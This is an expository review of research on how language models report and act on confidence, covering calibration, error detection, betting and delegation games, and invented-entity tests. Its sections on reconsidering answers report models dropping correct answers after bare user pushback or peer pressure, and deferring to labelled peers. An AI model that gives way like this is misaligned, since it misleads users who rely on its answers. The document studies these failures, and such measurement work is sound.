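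The stored rating is more than a summary of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. The researchers infer that the model makes a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence was worse than average token probability at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

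### Detecting and correcting errors

The same stored signal seems to help models catch mistakes. In Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues' *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and stated its confidence. In a separate prompt that included its answer, the model then judged whether the answer was correct, yes or no. Finally, it gave a second answer. The model always chose the most probable token, so random sampling could not explain a better second answer.

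Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model approved 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong, so a rejection was informative. Approval was much less so, since 18% of the approved answers were wrong, compared with 24.5% of all answers. The model changed nearly all the wrong answers it had rejected and about a quarter of the wrong answers it had approved. Roughly a third of these changes produced a right answer.

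Token probabilities can't explain how the model caught these errors. If a model always writes its most probable answer, its token probabilities never favor a different one. Among the wrong answers, the model's stated confidence predicted which ones it would reject (AUROC 0.74), but token probabilities did not (0.48). A probe trained on activations at the line break predicted this better (at least 0.89), even though the model computed those activations before it received the request to check its answer.

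The researchers tested whether this signal helps the model detect errors by replacing the answer's activations with averages. The model could then barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone recovered about 74% of that ability. Removing the signal only at the line break had no effect, because the last token of the answer carried much of the same information.

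The model was better at rejecting wrong answers that it had not written. Its d′, which measures how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, was 1.67 for its own answers and 2.57 for plausible wrong answers supplied by the researchers. It was also less inclined to say yes when judging the supplied answers. Ownership bias may explain part of this difference, but a model's own mistakes are the wrong answers it finds most convincing, so they should be harder to reject even if the model does not favour its own work.

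### Correctness or commitment

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, questions whether the stored signal mainly reflects correctness. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Each model was later shown its answer and asked either to commit, so that a fictitious user would see the answer, or to abstain. The models had rated their confidence before this choice was mentioned.

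The study compares how well stated confidence predicts whether the answer is right, the usual AUROC, with how well it predicts whether the model will commit to that answer. The AUROC for commitment was 0.16 higher on average. For token probabilities in the models that don't reason step by step, the two AUROCs were almost equal.

The fact that a model's confidence predicts its choices better than its correctness doesn't alone show that confidence measures something other than correctness. Suppose the confidence is a sincere but imperfect estimate of whether the model is right, and the model abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. Its confidence will then predict perfectly whether it abstains, but only imperfectly whether it is right.

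Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether a model would commit to its answer, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not whether the answer was right (0.49). This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to stand by an answer, independent of the evidence for it. The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of that evidence. This is plausible for these models, where token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, but not for the reasoning models, where stated confidence was the better predictor in four of seven comparisons.

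Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed a similar result. Immediately after the answer, one probe predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, while another predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activation. In a steering test, Kumaran took the activation pattern for stated confidence and removed what it shared with token probabilities. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining pattern made it abstain more often. Steering it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it rarely abstained anyway.

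The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is not very surprising, because a model's choice is its own output and its activations can largely determine that choice in advance. Whether the answer is right also depends on facts the model may not have learned.

The same point helps reconcile this study with the error-detection study. Both find a signal that forms right after the answer, differs from token probabilities and influences what the model does next. The error-detection study treats this signal as an evaluation of the answer, but its probes score highest when predicting the model's own yes or no. A signal of commitment could also produce those scores.

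The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and only 2% of its right ones, which is better evidence of error detection. In the commitment study, the non-reasoning models also abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in every comparison, but the difference was smaller, at 3 to 22 points.

The signal therefore carries some information about correctness in both studies, but the amount differs. The questions may explain part of the difference. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 on the trivia in the error-detection study, but only 0.51 to 0.68 for the non-reasoning models on the harder multiple-choice questions in the commitment study. A review that uses this signal can catch some errors, but it will more often reaffirm an answer the model was already committed to. Independent replication would help, since Kumaran led all the studies of the stored signal described here and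 did much of the work on models from his employer, Google DeepMind.

### Reconsidering and giving way

When a user objects to an answer, a model may have good reason to lose confidence. Suppose it is 80% confident in one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

The model should become less confident but keep its answer. If the adviser had agreed, its confidence should have risen to about 90%.

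Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used this calculation as a standard. Their second prompt often included advice from another, fictitious model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The models they tested gave opposing advice much more weight than supporting advice, a larger difference than Bayes' rule can justify. The same models could therefore stick to an answer too strongly when nothing opposed it, yet lose too much confidence in it after opposing advice.

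*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested how models respond to objections that contain almost no information. Four models answered 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. The researchers then replied "Are you sure?" or, in a separate conversation, "You are wrong!", whether or not the answer was right. The table shows how many right answers each model lost and how many wrong ones it corrected.

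| Model | Right at first | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Corrected after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" | Corrected after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the clearest case of a model yielding to a challenge. When told it was wrong, it corrected only one more wrong answer than when asked if it was sure, but abandoned 84 more right answers. More careful checking should have found more mistakes without losing so many right answers. GPT-5.2 showed the opposite weakness. It abandoned more than half of its right answers when asked if it was sure, but fewer than a quarter when told it was wrong. Saadat and Nemzer suggest that the two phrases trigger different conversational habits.

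In a third version, Saadat and Nemzer asked each model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100. The model gained that many points if its answer was right and lost them if it was wrong. They interpret a high total as good calibration, but the rule rewards exaggeration. A model with more than a 50% chance of being right does best by claiming 100. Gemini 3 Pro's total was 13,795, and it would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100 every time.

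The other models' totals still imply a minimum gap between their average confidence in right answers and in wrong ones. GPT-5.2 got 8,543 points from 133 right answers and 67 wrong ones. With ratings between 1 and 100, that total is possible only if its average confidence was at least 29 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the minimum gap is 24 points. So both models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, yet they abandoned many right answers when challenged. A change of answer is therefore poor evidence that a model was unsure of its original answer.

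The benchmark's main score doesn't isolate this problem either, because it averages a model's accuracy before and after the challenge. A model that changes ten right answers to wrong ones and corrects ten others gets the same score as if it had changed nothing.

Pressure can also come from other models. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer a multiple-choice question, read the answers of six simulated peers, and answer again. When three peers gave the right answer and the others each gave a different wrong one, the models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers. That share rose to 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. The models corrected 32.7% of their initially wrong answers when the peers' answers were mixed and 51.5% when all six peers were right.

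The comparison exaggerates how much easier it is to mislead a model than to correct it. In the mixed group, the right answer already had the most votes, so changing to six wrong peers was a bigger shift than changing to six right ones. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are likely to be harder. A model should often give weight to agreement among six peers, so following them isn't always a failure of judgement.

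Labels such as "team leader" drew the models towards a peer's answer whether it was right or wrong, which is a better sign that the models were deferring to their peers. As the number of labelled peers rose from one to five, the rate at which models switched to those peers' answer rose by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong.

Qu and colleagues then asked the models to reflect on the whole conversation and revise their answers if necessary. When all the peers had been wrong, the models abandoned 41.2% of their right answers after reflecting, down from 63.9% without reflection. But when all the peers had been right, the models also corrected fewer of their wrong answers, 33.4% instead of 52.7%. They were mostly returning to their first answers rather than working out which answer was right, so a prompt to reconsider can make answers more stable without improving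 the model's judgement.

### What a small revision can mean

If a model's confidence hardly changes after a review, its first judgement may already have been sound. Such a model would be well calibrated and have a high AUROC both before and after the review.

The change may instead be small because of anchoring, in which the second judgement stays close to what is already in the model's context. A fresh prompt removes the earlier confidence figure but not the answer, so a researcher should also move the answer to the user's turn. If the model's confidence then changes even though the question and answer are the same, the original review was not an independent assessment.

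The model may still retrieve a stored rating in this test, since it may form much the same rating whenever it reads the same question and answer, whoever seems to have written them. To test whether a fuller review would help, a researcher could ask the model to solve the problem again before giving its second rating. If this raises AUROC, the quick review missed evidence the model could have found.

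Another check is to replace some of the model's right answers with plausible wrong ones and ask for its confidence again. A model that assesses the answer itself should become less confident. If its confidence hardly falls, the review is probably measuring how familiar the question looks or how readily the model approves any answer.

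## Checking stated confidence against repeated answers and choices

Researchers can check a model's stated confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. They can also offer the model a choice, such as a bet or a chance to get help, and see whether its choice matches its stated confidence. Asking the model to rate its confidence a second time adds little if it only repeats its first judgement.

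### Counting repeated answers

To measure answer agreement, a researcher asks one question in many separate conversations, groups the answers that mean the same thing and calculates the share of answers in the largest group. If 20 conversations about the capital of Australia produce 14 answers of "Canberra", 5 of "Sydney" and 1 of "Melbourne", agreement is 70%. Grouping is easy when the answers are letters in a multiple-choice test. For free text, researchers often use another language model to check whether two answers mean the same thing. The sampling temperature has to be well above zero, or agreement will be close to 100% even on questions the model can't answer reliably.

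Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and asked each one 100 times to measure how often the answers agreed. The more recent studies described here use 10 to 50 samples.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared three signals from GPT-4.1 mini, namely agreement among its answers, verbal confidence and P(True), on 50 questions from GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Verbal confidence was the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100, and P(True) was measured for the model's most common answer. The table shows how well each signal ranked questions where that answer was right above those where it was wrong.

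| Signal | Rank correlation with correctness | 95% interval | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | 0.31 | 0.05 to 0.57 | 50 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.21 | −0.10 to 0.49 | 39 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.45 | 50 |

Agreement did better, but the intervals overlap so much that another 50 questions could easily reverse the order. The figure for verbal confidence also covers only 39 questions, because Ding couldn't extract a rating for the rest.

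Repeating an identical prompt shows how stable an answer is in only one context. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, therefore put a neutral sentence on the same topic before the question and check whether the answers change. For instance, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. They call the stability of the answers cross-contextual consistency, and measure it in 16 models, using 30 answers to each original question and 30 to its altered versions.

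On SimpleQA, this measure had an average AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.792 for ordinary agreement and 0.490 for stated confidence, which was no better than guessing. Its AUROC was higher than that of agreement on all six benchmarks, though only by 0.015 to 0.079. Calibration on SimpleQA improved much more, with ECE falling from 0.393 to 0.166.

Wu and colleagues compare the whole spread of answers with and without the added sentence, so a model can in principle get a perfect score even when it is plainly unsure. For example, it could name Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time in both conditions. The measure is therefore best read alongside ordinary agreement.

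### Agreement on a wrong answer

Ding's main data show how often a model can repeat the same wrong answer. For these data, 53 participants in a graduate computing course collected 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1, 50 per question. Agreement among answers was positively related to correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59.

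The largest model was the most consistent and had the weakest correlations. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement was still somewhat informative, since the published figures imply that the model was right in only about a third of the remaining cases. But treating agreement as a probability would have led to severe overconfidence, with an ECE of 0.41. GPT-4.1 mini gave consistent answers less often, yet was slightly more accurate. When it was prompted to reason step by step, its error rate on high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%.

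Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding asked 48 of the questions again with the options shuffled. The mini model's most common answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of questions, and the larger model's did on 56%. Both models also chose option D too rarely, regardless of its content. A model that tends to pick C can reach high agreement without knowing any chemistry. Researchers can remove this effect by shuffling the options before each sample.

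GPT-4.1 is now an old model, but a small follow-up on three Claude models found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less accurate (58% against 63%). Among answers with at least 80% agreement, Opus was wrong 36% of the time and Sonnet 20%. The follow-up used only ten samples for each of 48 questions, so the difference between the two models could be partly due to chance.

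Asking a model from another company does not reliably catch such errors. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on 10 of the 14 shared questions that both got wrong. About five matches would be expected by chance, given how often each model picks each letter. The models may have learned the same misconceptions, although Ding warns that some of the questions are ambiguous or have wrong answers in the key.

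### Disagreement among right answers

Agreement can also make a model look unsure when it gives several right answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two questions in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*. A model asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol answers acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so agreement is 90%. When it is asked to name a headache drug sold without prescription, 18 of its 20 answers are again right, but 6 are acetaminophen and 12 are ibuprofen. Agreement is therefore only 30% for acetaminophen and 60% for ibuprofen.

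To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 factual questions, each with one, two, four or six right answers. Many come from templates such as "Name one person who received this award between these years", so the researchers could vary the number of right answers by changing the years. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B as percentages.

| Right answers available | Accuracy | Answer agreement | Verbal confidence | P(True) |
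|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 94.8 | 79.2 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 | 94.7 | 79.0 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 | 93.1 | 76.8 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 | 92.3 | 75.4 |

Agreement between repeated answers was within about 3 points of accuracy for questions with one right answer, but 26 points too low for questions with six. Verbal confidence barely changed and was far too high throughout, by 47 points at the top of the table and 31 at the bottom. Agreement fell more in larger models. From one right answer to six, it dropped by 15 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model has learned more of the right answers and so alternates between them.

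Wang and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the likely answers instead of counting only the most common one. In the headache example, this would give the model credit for both drugs. But it would also add the probabilities of Canberra and Sydney, even though only one of them can be the capital. They report that their method stays well calibrated on single-answer questions, but a sum of probabilities cannot by itself show whether two answers are compatible. A more cautious approach is to measure agreement only on questions with exactly one right answer.

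### Wording that matches agreement

Agreement among a model's repeated answers can be used to predict correctness and also to judge how firmly the model should word its answer. Faithful calibration is the match between the confidence a model expresses and this agreement. It suits the proposal by Yona and colleagues that models should still give doubtful answers but express the doubt.

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, score a response by splitting it into separate claims. Another language model rates how decisively the response words each claim, from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues then obtain 20 further responses to the same question and calculate the share that support the claim. The score for a response with N claims is

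faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ |decisivenessₙ − agreementₙ|

Their example is the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". If its wording scores 1 for the claim about his profession and 0.5 for the one about his birth year, and the further responses support these claims 100% and 90% of the time, the gaps are 0 and 0.4. The response is too hesitant about the year, and its faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap, or 0.8.

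A model can be faithfully calibrated even when its answers are wrong. If it says "The capital of Australia is definitely Sydney" in all 20 conversations, it is perfectly faithful. A model can also be calibrated to the truth without being faithful. If it gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated to the truth, but it is unfaithful if it repeats some of those answers every time and others only one time in five. In Li and colleagues' terms, faithful calibration tests self-expression, while calibration to the truth also depends on self-knowledge.

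The study covered 16 models and ten datasets. Each dataset's score is the average faithfulness over all levels of agreement, with each level weighted equally. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' averages ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedging, even when the model was very unsure. With the best of four short instructions for each dataset, the averages rose to 0.50–0.62.

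These scores are less impressive than they may look, because a model could get 0.75 without distinguishing between claims, by wording every one at a decisiveness of 0.5. A model that is always fully decisive gets 0.5, since its wording is right when agreement is 100% and increasingly wrong as agreement falls. Correlations between decisiveness and agreement are therefore more informative, and they were positive and statistically significant in only 2 of the 16 models.

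The study also found that methods for improving calibration to the truth can make wording less faithful. One such method has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. For GPT-4o mini on questions from the PopQA dataset, this lowered the faithfulness score from 0.57 to 0.21. Prompts designed for faithfulness worked better. Liu and colleagues had a language model write instructions for another model to reflect on its certainty and word its answer accordingly. They report improvements of up to 61%, and human judges preferred the new responses in 83% of comparisons.

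Faithful calibration has the same weaknesses as agreement. For example, a model that confidently says "ibuprofen" when several drugs would work gets a low score because its other answers differ. The automated ratings of decisiveness also correlated with human ratings at only about 0.65. The 20 further responses came from beam search, which looks for the most likely sequences of words, so they do not show exactly how often the model would give each answer in ordinary use.

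### Bets, searches and challenges

Researchers can test whether a model relies on its stated confidence by examining its choices. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025), Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues ran three such tests on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the betting test, the models first estimated the probability of future events, using questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, each model had $100 to bet on the same event, at odds set by the site's forecast. If a model gives an event an 80% probability and the site's forecast is 60%, the model should bet that the event will happen, because betting against it would contradict the model's own estimate.

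Each model bet on the side implied by its stated probability in at most 79% of cases. The GPT models bet against their stated probabilities in most cases, which is worse than choosing at random. Six of the seven models chose the right side in every version of a practice bet on a fair coin, so they had no trouble with the arithmetic.

A sensible bettor might treat the market's figure as evidence and move her estimate from 80% towards 60%. She would then have reason to bet less, but not to bet on the other side. The market's figure can therefore explain some of the badly sized bets that Pal and colleagues observed, but not the reversals.

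In the search test, each model could answer a trivia question directly or use a search tool. According to the prompt, the tool gave reliably correct answers, and the model was to search only if it was unsure. Pal and colleagues checked only whether a model searched less often as its confidence rose, so they did not have to assume that "unsure" begins at any particular percentage. Scores could range from −1 for the exact opposite to +1 for perfect consistency. Most were moderately positive, but they were close to zero for Mistral Small when the researchers used stated confidence, and for Llama 3.1 8B when they used token probabilities.

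In the remaining test, the researchers told the model that its answer was wrong and recorded whether it defended the answer. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, although they had been among the worst at betting, so a model's consistency in one kind of choice does not reliably predict its consistency in another. The two Gemini models did no better than the small open models.

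Pal and colleagues also asked whether better calibrated models act more consistently. Across the eight combinations of test and confidence measure, the correlation between calibration and consistency averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 between accuracy and consistency. Both averages are rough because they come from just seven models.

Their comparison of confidence measures is harder to interpret. Confidence from repeated sampling had an average consistency score of 0.614, against 0.472 for token probabilities and 0.361 for stated confidence. But they used sampling only when challenging the open models, and stated confidence only for betting and searching, so the difference may come from the tests rather than the measures.

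### Delegating to a teammate

In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tests models through their choices rather than asking them to rate their confidence. His approach comes from research on animals, which cannot describe their certainty but can decline a difficult trial. In the Delegate Game, a model either answers each question or passes it to a teammate, with the aim of maximizing the team's score. The prompt includes earlier questions that show how good the teammate is. If the teammate is right 60% of the time, the model should keep the questions it has more than a 60% chance of getting right.

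Each model had already answered all the questions in a separate test, so Ackerman could check whether it kept the ones it had got right. He also controlled for clues anyone could use, such as the question's topic and length, and, for some models, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. These controls address the objection that models' confidence reflects only a shared sense of difficulty, though they may miss other clues.

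Many models kept more of the questions they had got right, but the relationship was weak. Across 17 models and four sets of questions, the highest partial correlation was 0.3, and few models showed a significant relationship on every set.

A model can be confident and wrong, so correctness is only a rough measure of confidence. Ackerman therefore repeated the analysis using the entropy of the model's token probabilities, which is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when several are about equally likely. With this measure, the best model's correlation was almost 0.5. This suggests that the models' choices depended on something related to their token probabilities, even though models don't have direct access to those probabilities.

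A team can score poorly even if the model correctly judged which questions it knew. In *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the same games, 8 of 11 models gained accuracy by delegating on GPQA, but only 2 did so on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too many. Most models did better than chance on every set when measured only on how well their choices matched their earlier right and wrong answers.

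Some models rarely delegated questions, even to a teammate who had been right every time. Ackerman thinks this reluctance may explain GPT-5's weak results. Further training as an assistant could make a model unwilling to delegate, regardless of its confidence.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a multiple-choice question it has answered before, without its earlier answer. Ackerman tells the model, truthfully or not, that the earlier answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Because any new wording can change an answer, in the control Ackerman tells the model only that its earlier response was lost and asks it to choose again.

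Several recent models changed their answers more often than in the control, though the effect was modest. According to the interim report, the four models with available token probabilities switched to their original second choice in 44% to 73% of cases, more than the 33% expected if they had picked randomly from the other three options. Entropy rose in the game for Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so they may have succeeded partly by making their answers more variable. Entropy fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which is better evidence that these models anticipated their earlier answers.

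### What MIRROR's betting gap measures

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) gives 16 models the same questions in several versions and compares their choices. In one version, the model answers freely. In others, it bets 1 to 10 points on its answer, decides whether to skip the question, chooses between a harder and an easier question, or decides whether to use a tool.

Wang's "MIRROR gap" is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet and its accuracy when it answers freely, averaged over eight subjects. Wang reports an average gap of 0.170 and concludes that every model is overconfident when betting, but the gap does not measure overconfidence. Its calculation does not include the size of the bets. All 16 gaps are positive, but an absolute difference cannot be negative, so this shows only that the two accuracies differ.

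Every model was more accurate when it had to bet. Llama 3.3 70B got 77% right with a bet and 50% without one. Because the betting prompt also requires a fixed format, Wang tested three models with the same format but a plain confidence rating instead of a bet. The format alone raised accuracy by an average of 4 points, and the bet added another 10. It is unclear why betting should help a model answer trivia or arithmetic questions.

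The bets are more relevant. When Wang converted them to a scale from 0 to 1 and treated them as probabilities, ECE ranged from 0.083 to 0.526. The average Brier score was 0.315, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50%. But a model wins or loses the amount it bets, so these rules reward exaggeration, as Saadat and Nemzer's did. A model that is 70% sure can sensibly bet 10, but the conversion treats it as 100% sure.

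Another experiment in MIRROR provides clearer evidence of overconfidence. Wang asked the models how likely they were to correctly answer questions that combined two subjects. Every model had an average confidence above 73% but was right less than 54% of the time.

The final experiment tests whether models act on information about their own weaknesses. Each task had two parts from different subjects, and the models could attempt a part or hand it over. Wang counted how often a model attempted a part and failed in subjects where its earlier accuracy had been low. This happened in 60.0% of cases when the model had no extra information, and in 60.5% when the prompt included its own earlier scores. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores reduced the rate to 51.4%. When software made and enforced the decision, the rate was 14.3%.

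These figures are approximate, since the model-by-model results for the first condition average about 65%, not 60%. The large final drop is also weak evidence about the models, because once the software takes a part away from a model, the model can no longer fail it. The model would not have failed about 39% of the parts handed over. Comparing the first two conditions is more informative, because the models failed just as often when they received accurate information about themselves.

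### Monitoring, control or report

A model's stated confidence can contradict its choices for several reasons, and the grades help to distinguish them. If the choices track correctness better than the stated confidence does, the model has information that its verbal report leaves out. If the stated confidence tracks correctness but the choices don't, the model's monitoring is working and its control is failing. If neither tracks correctness, the model probably has no useful signal to guide either.

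Few of these experiments allow the full comparison. Pal and colleagues think that poor measures of confidence and unstable behaviour both contribute to their results, and they doubt that a single fixed level of confidence underlies all of a model's decisions. The side the models bet on under one set of instructions agreed closely with the side they chose under another (a correlation of about 0.9), so the bets were not random. They might reflect a stable belief that the stated figures miss, or the models might be following a simple rule, such as backing whichever outcome the market favours.

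MIRROR's final experiment points more directly to a failure of control. The researcher gave the models their own scores, so poor monitoring cannot fully explain why the models ignored that information. But the scores were averages for whole subjects and did not show which questions were easy. A model that is usually bad at arithmetic may still be right to attempt an easy sum.

How well stated confidence predicts a model's choices probably also depends on the type of choice. In Kumaran's study of commitment, stated confidence predicted quite well whether a model would stand by its answer or abstain. That choice is close to a confidence rating, because the model judges the same finished answer both times. Betting against a market requires the model to compare its own probability with the market's, which leaves more room for error.

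A model that could answer either Canberra or Sydney might rate its confidence in one city and then, in a separate prompt, choose as if it were about to name the other. Showing it the same finished answer in both prompts removes this source of disagreement.

The researcher can then vary the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and a pass scores zero. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above k/(k + 1), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 95% for a penalty of 19. A model that claims 90% confidence should therefore answer at a penalty of 4 and pass at a penalty of 19. If it consistently switches outside that range, its choices imply a different confidence from the one it states, and grading its answers can show which is closer to its actual accuracy. If it switches back and forth as the penalty rises, its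 choices don't fit any single level of confidence.

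## Testing the measures with questions about invented entities

A model's confidence can match its choices, and even its accuracy, without depending on what the model has learned. Training data contains far more text about famous subjects than about obscure ones, and models answer questions about famous subjects correctly more often. If a model gave high confidence whenever a name looked familiar, its confidence would therefore seem to track its knowledge fairly well.

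Questions about invented entities separate familiarity from knowledge. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a model who signed the Treaty of Valmora, which they had made up. The model has nothing to recall, so its confidence can rest only on how familiar the question looks, including the sound of the name and the kind of fact requested.

Psychologists test people in a similar way, with over-claiming questionnaires that ask which terms a person knows and include some that don't exist, such as "choraline", which sounds like chlorine. *Assessing the nature of large language models* (2023) gave such a questionnaire to a GPT model, but dropped it after the model got a perfect score twice. However, an invented term is easier to spot when a question asks directly whether it is familiar than when a question assumes it exists.

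Some evidence suggests that models base their confidence partly on how familiar an entity is. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models typically rated their confidence 5 for famous entities and 3 for obscure ones, and the ratings varied little within either group. GPT-4o's confidence correlated at 0.31 with an entity's fame and at 0.21 with whether the model had known the fact. For Claude, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.39. Among obscure entities, fame did not predict confidence, but knowing the fact explained about 2% of the variation. The models' confidence therefore gave a little information about whether they knew a particular fact.

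### Building the questions

Researchers need names that look real, a check that the names refer to nothing, and questions that would also make sense for real entities. Jung and Gonen (2026) automated the first two in *PHANTOMBENCH*. Their software invents a technical term by replacing half the words in a real one, either with words from other terms or with new blends. For example, it turns "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" by blending "enteric" and "macromolecule". It invents an event or a work by joining a common pattern, such as "Battle for", to a rarer word from the same category, such as "Wagner".

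The software then searches for each candidate in Dolma, a public collection of 2.3 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, books and other sources. It discards any candidate that appears there in one of four capitalisation styles. This left 62,411 invented concepts, including 36,901 terms from medicine, science and law.

An exact search can miss a real entity whose name is spelled differently, and Dolma contains nothing written after 2023. Jung and Gonen suggest that researchers with fewer names to check could search the web instead. For a test of a few hundred names, it would also be sensible to check specialist databases, such as drug registers and gazetteers, and have a person review the results. The names are useful only for a limited time, because models may learn them once a benchmark is public, but an automated method can generate new ones.

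A phrase can be absent from the web and still have a sensible meaning. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin, so a model could reasonably explain the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. Jung and Gonen would count this explanation as a hallucination, because they count any information about an invented concept as one. For a test of confidence, it is safer to ask for something that can't be inferred from the name, such as a year or a person.

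Two people rated how plausible and specific the concepts were. The invented terms did not differ significantly from rare real ones on either rating. The invented entities were about as plausible as real ones but less specific. A few look scrambled, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital".

The third step is to put the invented names into the same questions as real ones. Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *FROM LOOPS TO OOPS*, took questions that ask for a list, such as the manga drawn by Ryoichi Ikegami, and replaced the real name with an invented one, Haru Tanemura. Because the rest of the question stays the same, any difference in the response comes from the name. In the Pythia family of models, invented answers made up about 15% of the output from models with fewer than a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. The smaller models repeated themselves more often.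 None of the models abstained, but this is weak evidence about current assistants, because the Pythia models only continue text and each prompt introduced a list of 25 items and ended with the number 1.

The real controls should include obscure entities as well as famous ones. Otherwise, a model could separate the real questions from the invented ones by fame alone. Jung and Gonen define a concept as common if it appears at least 500 times in Dolma and rare if it appears no more than 15 times. For measuring confidence, some of the rare controls also need to be questions that the model answers correctly, so that its confidence about unfamiliar names it has some information about can be compared with its confidence about invented ones.

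### Names that sound fake and names from fiction

Galeone and colleagues separate invented names that sound made up, such as the country of Karvistan, from those that can be recognized as fake only with knowledge of the world, such as the Treaty of Valmora. They also include real names that sound invented, such as Vanuatu, and obscure real facts, such as the capital of Nauru. If a model gives Karvistan low confidence only because the name sounds odd, it should give Vanuatu low confidence too. The sets are small, with only ten real names that sound invented. The controls also need checking, since Nauru has no official capital.

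Researchers can reduce the problem by matching the spelling of invented names to that of real ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, created invented statements in which pairs of neighbouring letters occur about as often as in real ones. But a name with ordinary spelling can still hint at an answer. One of their invented cities, Norminsk, suggests Russia or Belarus. Researchers could also train a simple classifier to tell the real names from the invented ones by spelling alone. If it succeeds, a language model could do the same without using any knowledge of the entities.

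Famous fictional entities are a different case because a model can recall a lot about them. For example, Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants, is in the Pacific Ocean. A model that gives this location with 95% confidence has recalled the cartoon correctly. Scoring the answer as a false claim about geography would mistake a misunderstanding of the question for poor self-monitoring.

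In *PRE-TRAINING INTERVENTIONS, EX POST FACTO*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) test real, fictional and invented entities separately. They have a model complete sentences such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and measure the probability of "real" relative to "fictional". Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real. On average, it rated real entities 87 points above invented ones and 85 points above fictional ones.

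These differences shrank sharply after Nutter and colleagues trained the finished model on documents describing an invented reality. The gap between real and made-up entities fell to 31 points, although the made-up entities in the test had nothing to do with the documents. In one case, the probability assigned to Harry Potter being real rose to 55%. A result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next. Before using a set of invented names, researchers should ask the exact version under test whether the named entities exist.

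### Scoring when there is nothing to get right

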